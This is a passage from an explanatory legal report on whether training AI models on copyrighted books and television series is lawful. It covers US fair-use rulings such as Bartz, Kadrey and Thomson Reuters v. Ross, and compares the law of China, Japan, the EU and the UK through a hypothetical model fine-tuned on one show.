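Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, set out to build a permanent library of "all the books in the world" and choose its training material from it. According to the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), it downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, and also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned every page. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued, and Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use on 23 June 2025.

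Alsup held that the training was fair use. He considered it highly transformative because the models learned from the books in order to write something different, much as a person might read widely before becoming a writer. He assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the writers' books. This did not change the result, because Anthropic had put filters between the models and its customers, and the writers did not claim that any infringing text had got through. He wrote that the case would have been different if it had. He also did not count competition from Claude's writing against Anthropic, and compared the writers' complaint to one about schools teaching children to write well.

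He ruled on the library separately. Scanning the purchased books was fair use because Anthropic destroyed each paper copy and replaced it with a single digital one. Building a library out of pirated books was not fair use, and later training on some of them did not excuse it.

Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated books for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Mills calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material, but this is misleading because Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful, and the money was for the pirated copies. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed his ruling on training.

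*Bartz* does little to help the developer of a single-series model. Alsup's ruling assumed that no infringing output reached the public, but people would use a model trained on *The Simpsons* mainly to get pictures of the Simpsons.

### Meta and market dilution

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors over the LLaMA models. Meta had also downloaded the books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. The experts in the case could not get the models to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. Chhabria also rejected the claim that Meta had deprived the authors of licence fees for training, which he considered circular.

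Judge Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), he wrote that harm to the market is "more important than the purpose for which the copies are made", and he accused Alsup of giving that harm too little weight. A company that trains a model on novels can then generate any number of novels, far faster than a teacher could train people to write them. These may take sales from the originals even if none of them copies any protected expression. Lawyers call this theory market dilution. In testimony to a Senate committee, Lee (2025), a law professor, quoted Chhabria's explanation that a model, unlike a human reader, learns by predicting a missing word, correcting itself and repeating this billions or trillions of times. Lee advised Congress to wait for more rulings before legislating.

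The authors had hardly argued dilution and offered almost no evidence of it, while Meta's expert had found no effect on their sales, so Meta won on that record. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only the thirteen authors, and he expected training without permission to be illegal in many other cases.

Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) objects that Chhabria's dilution theory treats copyright holders, working authors and future authors as one group, although their interests often conflict. It adds that parody and criticism might fail his test. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls dilution a speculative, collective harm that individual rights fit poorly. A flood of machine-made romance novels would hurt novelists equally whether or not Meta had copied their books, but only those whose books it copied could sue. Chhabria's best answer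 is that the statute tells courts to consider the effect of the use on the work's potential market, without requiring that the effect come from a copy.

The dilution argument would help some television owners much more than others. Chhabria doubted that machine-made books would cost Agatha Christie many sales, but thought they could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. By the same logic, a flood of generic cartoons would do little damage to *The Simpsons*, because its fans want that particular show. It might do real damage to an unremarkable family comedy whose viewers have no strong attachment to it.

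### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit issued a ruling that Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The Third Circuit hears federal appeals from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Technology companies often incorporate in Delaware, so copyright owners can sue many of them there.

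Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions for free, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which summarise each legal point and link to the relevant passage. Ross Intelligence made a program that let a lawyer type a question in ordinary language and get back relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, but the program didn't write any text of its own. These facts come from the opinion of the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026).

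To train it, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, which gave them "an easy way" to frame one. The passages they labelled great were usually the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross therefore took the wording of Westlaw's editors and, in practice, much of their judgement about which passages answer which questions.

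Ross's expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the court opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of them had been copied. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (Bibas, 2025), he revised his 2023 opinion in the case and rejected Ross's fair use defence without a trial.

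Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves and her two colleagues affirmed his ruling. She described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross argued that it used the headnotes for a different purpose, because Westlaw shows them to lawyers and Ross showed them to nobody. In a passage quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), she accepted that training was an intermediate step that "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But the step served a product that did the same job as Westlaw, so she called the use "minimally transformative" at best.

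*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the judges dealt with Ross's precedents. Ross cited Google Books, but Google scanned whole libraries to help people find books and perhaps buy them, while Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. Ross also cited software cases in which a company had to copy a program to reach the functional parts that copyright does not protect. But Ross did not have to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions. Montgomery-Reeves wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

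The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, since headnotes are mostly factual. On the amount used, Ross pointed out that it had taken less than 0.1 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The judges answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had taken more than it needed. Bibas had decided that factor in Ross's favour, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, so Ross did worse on it on appeal.

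The market factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Bibas had gone further in 2025 and held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough. Montgomery-Reeves summarizes the holding on appeal more narrowly, saying that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". Mills reports the appeal as if it rested on harm to the potential market for training data, and says that training is never fair where a licensing market exists or is emerging.

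### Does *Ross* apply to generative models?

The judges emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists how the case differed from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's program generated nothing, the headnotes involved little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from.

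For a television series, the first two differences work against the developer. Scripted fiction gets stronger protection than a summary of a legal point. Ross lost even though its customers never saw Westlaw's writing, whereas subscribers to a single-series model would see the show's characters. A developer could reply that a generative model at least creates something new, which both Alsup and Chhabria found highly transformative. That reply is much stronger for a chatbot that can draft a contract than for a program that only makes new episodes of one cartoon.

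Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says in its subtitle that the judges got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". The merger argument is that a point of law can be stated accurately in only so many ways. A court might yet accept that argument for headnotes, but it would not help anyone who trained on a sitcom. The group's concern about fair use is broader. In a brief quoted in IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025), it warned that Bibas's reasoning could inhibit artists who sketch famous paintings to study them and researchers who copy documents to extract facts. Most of those people do not sell a substitute for what they copied, so a court could easily distinguish them from Ross.

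In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025), the law professor who criticised dilution, made the sharper objection that Bibas had confused purpose with market effect. If a judge treats the wish to compete as a bad purpose and then counts the competition again as market harm, the defendant loses two factors because of one fact. But the Supreme Court's ruling on Warhol's portrait of Prince requires judges to ask whether a new use shares the original's purpose, which is difficult to do without noticing that the two products compete.

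The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, supported Thomson Reuters in the appeal and published *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). AI companies have relied heavily on the argument that nobody reads the training copies, and the Third Circuit gave that argument very little weight. Madigan is probably right that defendants should worry if their products are aimed at the same audience as the works used to train them. Companies whose models mostly write code and emails have less to fear from *Ross*, even if they trained them on novels.

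A model trained on a single series would also fail Sag's test. He argues in his 2026 brief that judges should decide whether training is transformative by looking at the model's outputs under realistic conditions. People who pay for a *Low Tide Ferry* generator ask it for Captain Brack, so those outputs would include a character from the series.

### Conflicting official advice

The Copyright Office described almost exactly this product in its May 2025 report on training, before any of the judges ruled in the book cases. It placed uses on a spectrum by how transformative they were. It thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative. Its example at the other end was a developer who further trains an image model on pictures from a popular animated series and offers it to the public to generate that series' characters. It placed models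 trained on one type of work to make more for the same audience, such as a music generator trained on recordings, in between and considered them modestly transformative at best.

The report also accepted the theory of market dilution, while admitting that it was new territory, and said that lost licence fees count where owners already sell training licences or are likely to. It said that filters which stop a model reproducing protected works should count in the developer's favour. However, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the United States has now filed in the OpenAI litigation in support of fair use for training.

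### The OpenAI cases

That litigation, *In re OpenAI*, combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Stein had earlier let the novelists' claims over ChatGPT's outlines go ahead. Rijo says that the publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he had not ruled by 11 November.

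OpenAI argues that training was transformative and that ChatGPT rarely copies. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers reply that neither the training nor ChatGPT's fetching of their articles to answer questions is fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told Stein that the training was probably fair use but the fetching probably was not.

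Counting verbatim passages would mean little for video, because a character can be copied without repeating a frame. Film and television companies are nonetheless watching the case. Hendrix reports that Stein allowed 56 outside briefs, including one that Midjourney and the video company Runway joined on OpenAI's side. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the two Writers Guilds backed the plaintiffs. The Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh, argued that training licences are workable. If a real market for those licences exists, Chhabria's circularity objection is weaker. Sag contends in his brief that licensing at the scale of the whole internet is impossible. Even if he is right, a developer who wants thirty episodes of one show knows whom to ask for a licence.

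### Two developers, thirty episodes

Suppose a company fine-tunes a video model on all thirty episodes of *Low Tide Ferry* and sells subscriptions to people who want more of the show. A bigger company trains a general-purpose model on a hundred million clips, among them the same thirty episodes. Neither has a licence. On the rulings so far, the four factors would probably come out like this:

| Factor | Fine-tuned on the one series | General-purpose model |
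|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Against fair use | Leans towards fair use, if the outputs are varied |
| Nature of the work | Against, with little weight | Against, with little weight |
| Amount used | Against | Depends on the purpose |
| Market | Strongly against | Depends on evidence and on filters |

Judges look at what the product is for, so the purpose of the copying changes with the product. The smaller company's customers want what the show's viewers want, so the company is in Ross's position. Nobody can teach a model to draw Brack without pictures of Brack, but the software cases excused necessary copying to reach things that copyright does not protect, and Brack is protected. A developer who wanted only the show's thick outlines and two colours could make a better argument from those cases. That developer would still have to explain why it did not pay an artist to draw new pictures in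 that style, which would have been slower and more expensive but possible.

The bigger company's case depends heavily on how broadly a judge describes its purpose. Making video is the studio's purpose too, but building a tool that can produce an advert, a physics demonstration or a storyboard is quite different. The Third Circuit described Ross's purpose fairly generally, as helping people find the law, and a studio would ask for an equally general description. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were impressed by the variety of things a language model can do, but a video generator can do fewer, and many of them are entertainment.

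The third factor concerns how much of the owner's work the defendant took, so the size of the training collection should not matter. The bigger company copied all thirty episodes in full, even if, as it may argue, the show was a tiny part of its data. Ross's argument about its tiny share of Westlaw failed for a similar reason. Copying entire works can still be fair if a transformative purpose requires it, so this factor tends to follow the first one.

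The studio has little need for the dilution theory against the smaller company, whose product directly replaces new episodes and the licences that the studio could sell. Against the bigger company, it would need evidence of market harm. If users regularly get Brack from the general-purpose model, as studios say happens with their characters on Midjourney, the studio can argue ordinary substitution. If filters prevent that, it can argue only dilution and lost training fees. Sag accepts that a harm narrower than dilution, which he calls "indirect expressive substitution", may count in some circumstances. Imitation of one identifiable show seems more likely to qualify than a general flood of cartoons.

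The researchers who fine-tuned a model on *Tom and Jerry* would have a better defence than the subscription company, because they wanted to test a method and sold nothing. The same weights could become much harder to defend if someone later charged for access to them. A company that fine-tunes a base model may also lack a good defence even if the base model's developer has one.

### Where the episodes came from

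The judges disagree about how piracy affects fair use. Alsup treated downloading pirated books for a library as a separate use, which later training could not excuse. Chhabria considered the downloading in light of the training it served, which made it relevant but not decisive. Sag's brief considers piracy under the market factor, and the Copyright Office said that knowingly using pirated copies should count against a developer but not settle the matter. A developer who uses file-sharing software may face another claim, because such programs often upload pieces of a file while downloading the rest. Chhabria left such a claim against Meta to be decided later, and a defence based on training does not obviously cover distributing episodes to others.

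Dishonesty can also hurt a fair use defense. According to Brinsa, the Third Circuit noted in a footnote that Ross had tried to access Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the rules, and that one of its employees had posed as a solo lawyer. The judges said this conduct counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use.

Buying the discs carries a legal risk that buying printed books did not in *Bartz*, because DVDs are encrypted. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to break a technical measure that controls access to a work, with damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ruled against VidAngel, a company that bought discs of films, removed the encryption and streamed versions with the sex and swearing cut out. The judges held that buying a disc does not include permission to decrypt it. The same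 court had held in 2010 that a copyright owner can win such a claim without proving infringement. A developer in California could therefore persuade a judge that training was fair use and still be liable for ripping the discs.

Copying from streams is riskier still, because a subscriber never owns a copy, the service's terms normally forbid recording, and the video is usually encrypted. Plaintiffs have started to sue AI companies over how they obtained material. The Runway suit concerns the scraping of YouTube videos, and Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 partly for getting round technical protections. Recording an unencrypted television broadcast involves no decryption, but the copying would still have to be fair use. The Librarian of Congress has exempted some university researchers who decrypt films they own to analyse them by computer, but a company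 selling new episodes could not use that exemption.

Damages for thirty episodes would be modest by the standards of the book cases. At the *Bartz* rate of $3,000 a work, the smaller company would owe $90,000. If the studio had registered its copyrights in time, a court could award up to $150,000 for each episode wilfully infringed, for a total of $4.5 million. The studio would probably care more about having the model destroyed. The statute lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them, and a model that generates *Low Tide Ferry* on request arguably fits that description.

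## How do Japan, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom answer?

An American ruling on *Low Tide Ferry* would not determine what people may do with the show in other countries. Each country applies its own copyright law to what people do there, although nearly all protect foreign works under the Berne Convention, a treaty. If a company fine-tuned its model in Tokyo and sold the episodes in Paris, Japanese law would govern the training and French law the sales. Chinese courts have already ruled on models that generate characters from television series, including small models that users trained for the purpose, so this section starts with China.

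### China

Ultraman is a silver and red giant who fights monsters. The Japanese studio Tsuburaya Productions has made television series about him and his successors since 1966. A Shanghai company known as SCLA holds the exclusive Chinese licence, and it won lawsuits against two AI services in 2024.

One was a website that the court called "Tab", a chatbot that also produced pictures. SCLA typed requests such as "generate an Ultraman Dyna", one of the heroes, and got pictures that resembled him, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. Tab had not developed the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Awaken, the warrior of light* explains that the pictures came from another company's system.

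On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court applied a test much like the American one. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that the judges presumed Tab had access to Ultraman, because he is famous in China and large streaming sites such as iQiyi show the series. They found the pictures substantially similar without needing training records.

Pictures that only copied the hero infringed the right of reproduction. When SCLA asked for "Ultraman with long hair", it got the usual figure with hair added, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025). Other pictures kept part of the original expression of Ultraman Tiga, another of the heroes, and gave him new features. Mondaq's *The Guangzhou Internet Court Concludes First Instance Hearing* reports that the court held these to be adaptations, so the new features did not excuse Tab.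 The Chinese adaptation right covers changing a work to create a new one, and is similar to the American right to prepare derivative works.

Tab also neglected duties that China's 2023 rules impose on generative AI services. It gave copyright owners no way to complain, and it didn't warn users about infringement or label its pictures as AI-made. The court ordered it to adopt technical measures to stop users generating infringing pictures. SCLA also wanted Ultraman removed from the training data, but the court refused because Tab had not trained the model. SCLA asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000, or about $1,400.

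In the United States, Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the pictures. The Guangzhou court treated the service in its case as the infringer, even though that service had not built the model.

The second service, run by Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, let customers upload pictures, train a LoRA on them and share the result. National Law Review's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) shows an Ultraman LoRA from the platform and a picture made with it. Once a customer had published one, other customers could put Ultraman into new scenes without collecting pictures of him.

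The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable in September 2024 for contributing to infringement of the right to make works available online. The city's Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling on 30 December. The appeal judges found that the platform should have known that users were training infringing models and had not taken effective steps to prevent it, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). SCLA had again asked for 300,000 yuan but received 30,000, and the court rejected its separate unfair competition claim, as Hogan Lovells reports.

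The platform had to remove the infringing pictures and models, but the court refused to order it to delete everything related to Ultraman. Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI-Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China* explains that customers could still use the character lawfully for study, research and personal enjoyment.

An American court might well have reached the opposite result on contributory liability. The Hangzhou platform was liable because it should have known about the infringement, but under *Cox* even actual knowledge of customers' infringement is not enough.

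A third case comes closer to a ruling on a model trained on a single series. It concerned Medusa, a serpent queen in *Fights Break Sphere*, a Chinese fantasy franchise that includes an animated series. A defendant named Li trained a LoRA on pictures of her, published it, and posted albums and short videos made with it. On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai found that Li had reproduced Medusa's original expression while extracting the source material and while training, publishing and using the LoRA. The case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* adds that Li did so for commercial purposes.

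Under that ruling, the training itself is infringement. A fan who trains a LoRA on *Low Tide Ferry* and sells the results would be in Li's position. A fan who keeps both the LoRA and the pictures at home could rely on China's exception for personal study, research or enjoyment, which Li could not. The judges cleared the platform Li used because it had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement, and nobody had shown it was at fault. That outcome is hard to reconcile with the one in Hangzhou, unless the Hangzhou platform had done less to prevent copying. The Shanghai court had not published its judgment when Chambers described the case, so this comparison relies on summaries. Neither ruling binds other Chinese courts.

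None of the three cases decides whether a developer may train a general-purpose model on a series. China's list of exceptions does not include AI training.

### Japan

Japanese law has an unusually broad copyright exception. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets anyone use a work in any way necessary for a purpose other than enjoying, or letting others enjoy, the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Ueno, in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, traces the exception to a 2009 provision and calls Japan the first country to adopt one for text and data mining. The present wording dates from 2018. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the exception applies to commercial developers, gives owners no way to opt out, and does not require the developer to have lawful access to the work.

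Most cases therefore depend on "enjoyment", which means satisfying a viewer's intellectual or emotional wishes through the work, as AIPPI's *Generative AI Development & Copyright Protection* explains. A family watching *Low Tide Ferry* enjoys it in this sense, but someone who has a computer process the same episodes to learn how water moves does not.

In March 2024 an expert council of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body responsible for copyright, published the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan". The agency wanted to address concerns about generative AI "without waiting for court precedents to accumulate", according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. The General Understanding does not bind judges. Its most important point for television is that Article 30-4 does not apply if the developer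 has a purpose of enjoyment alongside the analytical one, even if enjoyment is not the main aim.

In August 2024 the agency gave examples of training that the exception does not cover. One is additional training, such as deliberate overtraining, that is meant to produce works similar to the training data. Another is training on one creator's works to generate that creator's expression. The university computing association AXIES reproduces these examples in its teaching material.

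This describes a single-series model almost exactly. A company that fine-tunes a model on thirty episodes so that subscribers can watch Captain Brack do something new wants them to enjoy the studio's expression, so it would need a licence. The developer of a general-purpose model could copy the same episodes without one. If a developer wanted only the thick outlines and the two colours, whether it needed a licence would depend on what the episodes have in common. Japanese law does not protect style either, but the council thought that one creator's works may also share protected expression, and training meant to reproduce that expression loses the exception.

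Article 30-4 also excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The standard example is copying a database that its owner sells for AI training. If the studio sold its episodes in that form, a developer could not copy the database without paying. But the council did not accept the market dilution theory that Judge Chhabria favoured in the *Kadrey* case. It acknowledged that large numbers of machine-made works in an artist's style might reduce demand for the artist's own work, but thought Article 30-4 did not cover this kind of harm, provided the new works did not share the artist's creative expression.

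The council applied ordinary copyright rules to a model's output. An output infringes if it is similar to the protected expression of an earlier work and whoever made it relied on that work. If the developer trained the model on *Low Tide Ferry*, the council would presume reliance even when the user typed a vague prompt and had never heard of the show. A developer might rebut the presumption by showing that technical measures stop the model from reproducing the training material.

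If a model very often produces works similar to its training data, the council added, a court might treat the model as a copy and order its destruction. Japanese judges could therefore treat a model trained on one series much as the U.S. Copyright Office would treat one that had memorised its episodes. Japan has no general fair use defence and no exception for parody. Its private-use exception allows an individual to generate an episode for use at home, but not to post it online.

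After OpenAI released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, users posted many videos of anime characters. Japan's minister for intellectual property strategy, Minoru Kiuchi, said in October that the government had asked OpenAI not to infringe Japanese copyrights. Later that month CODA, a trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli, asked the company to stop training on its members' works without permission. OpenAI had at first expected owners to object if they did not want their characters used. CODA said that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that letting owners object later does not excuse infringement.

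That is right about videos of recognisable characters, but doubtful as a general statement about training, since Article 30-4 requires no permission unless the developer also had a purpose of enjoyment. CODA's best argument is that a video service whose users mainly make anime for fun has such a purpose, even though its model is general. No Japanese court has ruled on whether users' habits can change how earlier training is classified.

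### The European Union

EU directives set common rules on copyright, and national courts apply them. When a national court is unsure what a directive means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union. The main text on training is the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. It defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as "patterns, trends and correlations".

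The directive has two exceptions for mining. Article 3 lets universities, museums and similar bodies copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for mining, including for profit, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material online, the owner should make the reservation machine-readable, such as with a notice that automated collection programs can detect.

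Unlike a Japanese studio, an EU studio can reserve its rights, in which case a commercial developer needs a licence even for a general-purpose model. If the studio does not reserve them, Article 4 may also cover a model trained on a single series, because it has no equivalent of Japan's enjoyment test. But a developer who downloads pirated episodes does not have lawful access and cannot rely on either exception. An opt-out on the studio's own website may give little protection to clips that fans have posted elsewhere.

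Courts disagree about whether Article 4 covers training. In the case over memorised song lyrics, the Munich court held that Article 4 did not cover what OpenAI had done. Wyczik (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticised that ruling for mistaking training for copying.

The Court of Justice will soon rule on its first generative AI case, *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains about Google's chatbot Gemini, which summarised for a user an article from one of the publisher's websites about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini also described the size of the pool, the depth of the water and the public's objections, none of which the article mentioned. The publisher relies on a special EU right that covers online use of press publications, not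 on copyright in the articles.

On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, published his opinion. He thought the court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, but he answered them anyway. According to the CJEU's press release in Spanish, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the mining exception generally allows training language models on protected works. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that he may refine some of his views on these hypothetical questions in future cases.

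On outputs, Szpunar distinguished facts, which anyone may repeat, from a publisher's way of expressing them. He thought a chatbot's answer could infringe if the article's expression was so recognisable in it that the user no longer needed the article. He would hold the provider responsible if such uses were inherent in its business, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against them. If a court applied the same reasoning to television, a company selling new *Low Tide Ferry* episodes would be responsible for them, unlike an internet provider such as Cox, because its whole business is using the characters.

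The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow their adviser. They were still considering the case in late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had urged them to be cautious. If they answer only the questions about the chatbot's replies, the disagreement over training will continue.

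EU law is less uniform on adaptations than on mining. The 2001 Information Society Directive lets authors control reproduction of their works "in whole or in part", but the EU has no general adaptation right, and each country has its own. In Germany, for example, publishing an adaptation requires the author's consent unless the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the old one. In practice the reproduction right covers many new episodes, because they usually reproduce parts of old ones.

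In December 2025 the Court of Justice explained how much copying infringement requires, in two furniture disputes decided together and known as *Mio/konektra*. In one, another company accused the Swedish retailer Mio of copying its dining tables. The court held that a judge must ask whether the later product recognisably reproduces the creative elements of the earlier one, and it rejected overall visual impression as the test. This suggests that a claim over the teal and orange cartoon about railway hedgehogs, another of the imaginary videos, would fail in Europe too. For Captain Crake, the lookalike stork, a European judge would look for Brack's creative features, such as the ear trumpet and the counting, instead of asking whether the two characters give a similar overall impression.

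A new episode that does reproduce such elements needs an exception. EU law has one for caricature, parody and pastiche, and on 14 April 2026 the Court of Justice explained the pastiche part in *Pelham II*. In 1997 the music producer Moses Pelham had looped two seconds of a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk in a hip-hop song, and the band had been suing him for more than two decades. CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026) describes the exception as a way to balance copyright against freedom of the arts.

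The ruling limits the pastiche exception to certain kinds of creative reuse. As IPPT's *CJEU* (2026) summarises it, a pastiche must evoke existing works, be noticeably different from them, and use some of their characteristic elements to engage in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with them. The dialogue can be an overt imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. It need only be recognisable to someone who knows the original.

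*Pelham II* helps only some makers of unofficial episodes. Someone who reworks Captain Brack into an openly old-fashioned silent film, as a tribute to the show, has a much better argument in Europe than in the United States, where a tribute has no special standing. But the *Low Tide Ferry* wedding episode imitates the show as closely as possible and is meant to pass for a real episode, so viewers would not see any dialogue with the show. EU law also forbids member states from applying copyright exceptions in ways that conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and selling new episodes is how a studio normally exploits a series.

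Parody is also easier to establish in Europe. In 2014 the Court of Justice held in *Deckmyn*, a case about a political calendar that imitated a Belgian comic, that a parody must evoke an existing work, be noticeably different from it, and express humour or mockery. The joke does not have to be about the original, so the episode in which Brack and Pim charge the dead for hand luggage could qualify, even though an American judge might call it satire. A court would still have to balance the interests of both sides.

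### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the 2019 directive and never adopted it. Its only exception for text and data mining, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, covers non-commercial research by someone with lawful access to the work. A company that trains a video model in London on episodes of a series in order to sell a service therefore needs a licence.

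The UK government had considered changing this. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the four options it had put to the public: leaving the law alone, requiring licences in all cases, a broad exception for text and data mining, or such an exception with an opt-out for owners. The government had preferred the exception with an opt-out. Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026) reports that it abandoned that preference in March 2026 without choosing another option. A House of Lords committee had recommended licensing first and no exception for commercial mining, according to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

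By June the UK government was concentrating on transparency, technical standards and enforcing existing law, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026). The government's report did not settle whether and how training infringes copyright (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers can also train abroad. In Getty's case against Stability AI, now on appeal, the High Court held that a model trained abroad was not an infringing copy when imported into Britain. A developer could still face a claim over episodes that British viewers generate with such a model.

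The British adaptation right applies to literary, dramatic and musical works, but not to films or drawings. It covers such things as translating a novel, turning it into a play or retelling it as a comic strip. To challenge the new episodes, the owner of a series would therefore rely mainly on the right to stop people copying a "substantial part" of the scripts, the character designs or the recorded images. British judges decide what is substantial by quality more than quantity, so one distinctive character may be enough.

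The best precedent concerns the BBC sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, about a market trader, Del Boy, who keeps trying doubtful schemes to get rich. A company staged an interactive dinner show in which actors played Del Boy and other characters in a new scenario. In 2022 a judge of the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court in London held that the show infringed copyright in both the scripts and the character of Del Boy, which was protected as a separate literary work. The judge pointed to Del Boy's sales patter, his misuse of French to seem sophisticated, his optimism and his sacrifices for his brother. Someone who generates a new episode with Del Boy in it would face much the same claim, and so might the maker of the AI-generated *Doctor Who*.

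In the United Kingdom, a similar look is not enough to infringe copyright. In 1999 the Court of Appeal rejected a film director's claim over a Guinness advert that imitated the jerky editing of his short film about a dancing man. The judges thought the two shared a technique, which copyright does not protect.

British law has an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, but the use must be fair. The company behind the dinner show relied on parody and pastiche, and lost because it had mostly reproduced the characters and their jokes. British courts may take *Pelham II* into account but don't have to follow it. Simkins' *Kraftwerk revisited* (2026) sets out the European test, which a faithful new episode would probably fail as well.

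A viewer at home has less protection in Britain than in the other places described here. Many EU countries allow private copying and compensate copyright owners, often through a levy on recording devices. The British government introduced a narrower exception in 2014, but the High Court struck it down the following year. A person in Leeds who generates an episode of *Low Tide Ferry* for private viewing may therefore infringe copyright, though it seems unlikely that a studio would find out or sue.

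### The four systems compared

| | Training on a series without a licence | When a new episode infringes | Main excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | No exception for AI training; a Shanghai court found that training a LoRA on one character for profit infringed | Access and substantial similarity; adding new features does not help | Personal study, research or enjoyment |
| Japan | Allowed, even for profit, unless the developer also wants people to enjoy the series' expression | Similarity to protected expression, and reliance on the original | Private use |
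| European Union | Allowed for research; otherwise probably allowed for lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out | Creative elements of the original are recognisable in it | Parody, caricature and pastiche; private copying in many countries |
| United Kingdom | Allowed only for non-commercial research | It copies a substantial part, which may be one character | Parody, caricature and pastiche, if fair |

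## Who owns a machine-made episode, and who can license one?

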